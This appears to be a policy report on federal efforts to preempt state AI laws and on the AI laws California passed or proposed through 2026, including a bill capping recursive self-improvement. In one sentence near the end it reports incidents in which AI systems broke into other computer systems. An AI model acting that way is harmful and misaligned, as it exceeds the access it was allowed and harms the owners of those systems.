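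If the agency withholds money over AI laws, the states will mainly object that Congress set the formula for dividing BEAD funds and never authorized the agency to hold them back for unrelated reasons. The order addresses this objection by stating that a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects. Bullock found this implausible because a transparency rule for AI developers is unlikely to stop anyone from laying cable. The states could also argue that the condition violates constitutional limits on federal grant conditions. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island accepted similar arguments when the Transportation Department tried to make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement.

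But the states would have a harder case here. The BEAD statute exempts the agency's decisions from the general law on administrative procedure. In suits under the statute, a court can overturn a decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock thought states might get around these limits by arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority altogether, but concluded that "no one knows for sure" who would win.

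The threat of losing BEAD money can influence states without ever being tested in court, though it will influence some more than others. During the fight over the moratorium, two commentators, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, warned that small conservative states with large rural populations need the money, while California and New York can afford to give it up. California's annual budget is more than $300 billion, so losing $449 million would hardly be a reason to give up its AI laws.

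The order also requires every federal agency to consider whether it can attach similar conditions to its discretionary grants, which may involve more money than BEAD. These grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that the federal government gives state and local governments. A state could keep such a grant by agreeing not to enforce its AI law while the grant lasts. Most of these grants are probably safe, because Congress didn't create them to discourage AI regulation, but some agencies have wide discretion. The order set no deadline for the agencies' review.

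### The return to Congress

The request for legislation raises no comparable legal problem, because a president may recommend any bill and Congress may ignore it. On March 20, 2026, the White House published its recommendation, a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Axios described it as a four-page list of priorities and expected Republicans to struggle to fit everything the White House wanted into a bill that both parties could support. Meanwhile, White House officials were calling legislators in Republican states to get individual AI bills changed.

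Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft on June 4. It would have blocked a narrower set of state laws than the 2025 moratorium, and for a shorter time. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Unlike the moratorium, it would also have imposed federal duties, requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. One safety group still thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

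The two then introduced the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reported on November 29 that the bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

On November 19 Trahan published a summary that calls for "floor preemption", which would leave the states more power. The federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving in place those that protect people better. This would make a large difference for California. SB 53 deals with risk transparency and incident reporting, so a ban on state rules in those areas could override it, while a floor would let it survive if it proved stricter than the federal law. But a floor would also do much less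 to reduce the patchwork of state laws, because the strictest states could keep their own rules, and somebody would have to decide which laws are "more protective".

The November midterm elections strengthened Trahan's position. Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers from January, and predicts that the elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that any AI bill will have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. When Broadband Breakfast reviewed the year at the end of November, Congress had not passed a preemption statute, and neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling.

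## The California laws at risk and how state lawmakers responded

None of these federal efforts had overturned a California AI law by the end of November 2026. CalMatters reported twice on what the state could lose, in Johnson's May 2025 story on the moratorium and in its December 2025 story on Trump's order.

### What the moratorium would have covered

Johnson reported that the moratorium would make more than 20 California laws from the previous year unenforceable and threaten 30 bills before the Legislature. The Markup's version of the story describes two of the bills. One would have made insurance companies report when they use AI to deny health care. The other would have made AI developers evaluate how their systems perform before anyone used them for decisions about jobs, health care or housing.

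Winters also named laws that protect voters from deepfakes and a proposal aimed at landlords who use AI to raise rents. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two of California's election deepfake laws anyway, one for violating free speech and the other for conflicting with a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote to Congress on May 12 that the moratorium "could rob millions of Americans of rights they already enjoy". One of the rights Johnson listed was the right to opt out when a business uses automated decision-making technology, but Californians could not use it yet. The ballot measure they approved in 2020 required the agency to write opt-out rules, which it was still drafting in May 2025. It finished them that September and gave businesses until January 2027 to comply. Winters was more accurate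 in saying that the moratorium could halt the agency's efforts to regulate the technology.

Becker told Johnson he couldn't tell which laws the moratorium covered. It seemed to cover his own AI Transparency Act, and he said delaying that law "for a year or two or 10" would do real harm. He was less sure about the state's privacy protections and another of his laws, which gives people a quick way to delete the personal information that data brokers hold on them. A court would probably have ruled that the moratorium didn't apply to the deletion law, since it doesn't regulate AI in any ordinary sense. But brokers use personal records to score people, and the House defined automated decision systems broadly enough to include scoring software, so a broker could have argued that the law interfered with such a system.

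### The four laws on the December list

After Trump signed his order, CalMatters listed four recent California laws that federal agencies might challenge. The story gives no bill numbers, but its descriptions match these statutes:

| Statute | CalMatters' description | What the law does | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AB 316 | Stops AI makers from blaming the technology in court | Bars the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously | January 1, 2026 |
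| AB 325 | "A prohibition on algorithms raising prices" | Bars the use of shared pricing algorithms in conspiracies or to coerce others on price | January 1, 2026 |
| SB 942 | Requires tools for identifying AI-made media | Makes large AI providers offer free detection tools and mark what their systems generate | August 2, 2026 |
| AB 2013 | Requires details about training data | Makes developers of generative AI post documentation of their training data | January 1, 2026 |

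Three of the descriptions are fair, though the first, of AB 316, is slightly narrow. According to the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the law applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers a hospital that relies on a diagnostic program as well as the program's maker. Defendants such as chatbot companies could not argue that the AI acted on its own, but they could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

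The description of AB 325 is wrong, because a store may still use an algorithm to raise its own prices. The law firm Paul Weiss' *California restricts use of common pricing algorithms* explains that AB 325 added two violations to the state's antitrust law, both about "common" pricing algorithms, meaning those that more than one business uses. A business breaks the law if it uses or distributes one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if it coerces another business into adopting the price that the algorithm recommends. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *California clarifies antitrust pleading standard* (2025) reports that lawmakers dropped the bill's original, stricter ban on pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data. The final version mostly applies antitrust law to software, so it is an odd target for a campaign against AI regulation.

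SB 942 started seven months later than planned because the Legislature postponed it in 2025. AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, according to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). AB 2013 is the only law on the list known to have faced a major court challenge. xAI sued at the end of December 2025, arguing that the required disclosures would expose its trade secrets and force it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued.

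CalMatters left out SB 53, the one California law that the leaked draft of the order had criticized. This was not an error, since CalMatters presented these four as examples. SB 53 requires safety protocols, makes the largest AI companies report the most critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The law was fairly mild by the time Newsom signed it in September 2025. Lawmakers had given up safety and liability provisions after the tech industry lobbied against them, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

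### Whether California was hit hardest

CalMatters predicted that the December order would probably hit California hardest because the state has passed the most AI laws and Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI are based there.

The House moratorium would have suspended nearly all state AI laws at once, so the number of laws in California is a good reason to expect that it would have been the most affected state. The number is a weaker guide to risk under the order. The Justice Department has to challenge laws one at a time, so a state with a single law that the administration strongly dislikes may be in more trouble than a state with 62 that it mostly ignores.

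Through November 2026, the order seems to have affected Colorado more than California. Colorado replaced the law that Trump had singled out, though its governor had long wanted to do so. California kept passing AI laws.

The location of the companies does little to support the prediction either. A San Francisco developer has to follow Colorado's rules if it sells its product there. The companies would benefit if state rules disappeared, while California's government and the residents its laws protect would lose. But Congress could still make the prediction come true. Few states besides California and New York have passed safety laws for the largest AI developers, so those two would lose the most if a federal statute overrode such laws.

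CalMatters mentioned the order's criticism of Colorado and said California lawmakers might revisit a similar anti-discrimination standard in 2026. They passed at least one such bill, SB 503. It would require developers of software that advises clinicians to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce foreseeable risks of bias, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The bill is much narrower than Colorado's original act, which also covered decisions about jobs and housing.

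### How state officials answered Washington

Thirty-five California legislators wrote to the leaders of the House and the state's congressional delegation on May 20, 2025, to oppose the moratorium. The announcement from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation*, stresses that members of both parties signed. Only three of the signers, Juan Alanis, Carl DeMaio and Joe Patterson, were Republicans, and Becker is not listed among the signers.

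In their letter, the legislators called the moratorium "reckless, unnecessary, and likely unconstitutional" and cited *Murphy*, the sports betting case, to support the constitutional argument. They conceded that a patchwork of state rules was undesirable and said they would support federal regulation of high-risk AI. Their disagreement with Obernolte was therefore largely about timing, since they wanted to keep the state laws until Congress had written a national standard and he wanted to suspend them before then.

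The announcement's four examples of harms that states needed to address all involve children. They include deepfake nudes of classmates and chatbots that form inappropriate relationships with minors. Focusing on children was probably the most persuasive case to make to Republicans, but it does little to defend laws about pricing or training data. Both the Cruz–Blackburn compromise and Trump's later request for legislation made exceptions for child safety but would have left most other state AI laws exposed to preemption.

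On June 23, 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta and the attorneys general of five other states asked senators to remove the moratorium from the budget bill (Hayek, 2025, *California AG Urges Senate Not to Override State AI Regulations*). When House leaders tried to pass preemption through the defense bill, Bonta wrote to the four party leaders in Congress on November 21, pointing to SB 53 and asking that any federal AI law be "a floor, not a ceiling" (California Attorney General, 2025). He also joined 35 other attorneys general in a letter against preemption. The signers listed by his office include the Republican attorneys general of Idaho, Kansas, Louisiana and Tennessee.

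Bonta and the legislators both argued that regulation hasn't driven the AI industry away, since California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The figure is good evidence against the strongest warnings. But most of the state's AI laws were less than two years old, and many of the companies had been in California for much longer, so it is hard to tell how the laws would affect investment over a decade.

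Becker was relieved by the Senate vote. He told The Markup that Congress "came to its senses" and that states needed flexibility "in the absence of a strong federal standard". That wording leaves room for preemption if Congress passes a strong law.

State Senator Tom Umberg, a Democrat from Santa Ana, was harsher about the executive order. CalMatters quoted his November statement about the leaked draft: "This order doesn't create new protections, it removes them." The statement overstates what an executive order can do.

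### What the polls asked

The December story cites two polls as evidence that the public supports AI regulation. In a Carnegie Endowment poll released in October 2025, nearly 80 percent of Californians agreed "strongly or somewhat" that safety should come before innovation. In a September Gallup poll, four out of five Americans wanted lawmakers to put safety first even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

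Gallup's result is the more informative of the two because its question mentioned a tradeoff. People tend to agree with statements interviewers read to them, and few would say they were against safety, so a question without a tradeoff probably overstates support. Combining "strongly" with "somewhat" also hides how many people hold the view firmly.

Neither poll shows whether people want Congress or the states to write the rules. Someone who wanted Congress to pass a strict safety law and override every state could have given the pro-safety answer in both. The results suggest that people oppose having no AI rules at all, which the 2025 moratorium could have caused in many areas. They reveal much less about support for a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which would replace some state rules with federal ones.

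### What California passed in 2026

Gus Rossi told Johnson in May 2025 that a moratorium would have a chilling effect on state lawmakers if it passed. It didn't pass, and the order issued instead doesn't seem to have deterred them much.

Newsom also faced pressure from union leaders, who urged him in February 2026 to take a stronger stand on AI (Johnson, 2026, *‘Be on the right side of history’*). He had vetoed several AI bills that unions supported the year before, and the unions said his decisions would affect whether they backed him for president. By the end of September he had signed seven of the nine AI bills they wanted and vetoed the other two (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*).

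Johnson published the first version of that story before Newsom had finished acting on the bills. Lost Coast Outpost still carries that version as *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), which says Newsom had "skipped over" several bills. The two bills he vetoed, apparently SB 903 and AB 2575, would have protected health care workers. SB 903 would have stopped companies from offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots, and AB 2575 would have protected clinicians who overrule an AI recommendation.

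The best known of the new laws is SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the result and must tell the worker about the system. Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at the firm DLA Piper, found no other state that bans relying solely on software. Before the bill reached Newsom, lawmakers weakened it by removing an appeals process, workers' right to sue to make an employer comply, and coverage of contractors.

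Johnson also listed three other worker laws that Newsom signed:

- AB 1979 keeps licensed professionals in charge of patient care and bars AI from independently performing clinical work that requires a license.
- AB 1883 stops employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their brains. It has an exception for tools used to ensure safety, which Johnson's summary leaves out.
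- AB 1331 restricts surveillance in workplace bathrooms. Johnson described it as a law on AI-powered surveillance, but Tobey and colleagues say it applies to tools without AI too.

Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, adds that Newsom had earlier signed bills to stop California State University from replacing its faculty with AI and to require that public school employees be human. Merchant also concedes that being the strongest was not hard, because the new worker protections were some of the only ones in the country.

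Children's safety was the other major subject. SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", requires companies that offer companion chatbots to assess the risks to children, undergo independent child safety audits, and limit by default how long a child can chat. Newsom also signed more than a dozen other bills to protect children from technology, several on data centers, and two to encourage monitoring of AI models.

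Many of these laws would be fairly safe under the preemption proposals of late 2026. The FRONTIER Act's exceptions should cover most of the rules on children, employers and hospitals. The 2025 moratorium would have been much worse for them, since a law like SB 947 regulates automated decisions directly. There is no evidence that lawmakers chose their subjects with preemption in mind, and unions and parents' groups had wanted such laws for their own reasons.

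### The proposed limits on AI development

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems broke into other computer systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

The resulting recommendations came out in November and went far beyond SB 53. They would require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. They would also allow limits on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on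 legislation after taking office. Newsom asked Congress to adopt the recommendations or treat them as a minimum.

Becker and Bonta proposed what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* called "speed limits" for AI, and Becker's office posted a video announcement dated December 4. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker introduced the bill as the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on December 7, the first day of the new session.

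The bill would apply to the five AI companies moving fastest, which Becker did not name. Each would have to:

- publish a monthly report on its most advanced models, showing how much computing power goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities;
- have independent evaluators verify the report;
- keep recursive self-improvement below a set share of its computing power;
- wait before using a new model internally to train others.

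The state's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to pass anything similar.

The bill would regulate AI development much more directly than any of the laws on CalMatters' December list. It could also give the Justice Department a stronger case, because companies do much of their computing in other states. A California limit on how they use it would be easier to attack as interference with interstate commerce than a rule about publishing safety protocols.

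The FRONTIER Act's limits on state transparency and audit rules would probably override the bill's requirements for monthly reports and their verification, but they don't clearly extend to its most intrusive part, the cap on computing power. Unless Congress widened the act, California might still be able to limit self-improving AI even if it could no longer make companies report on it.
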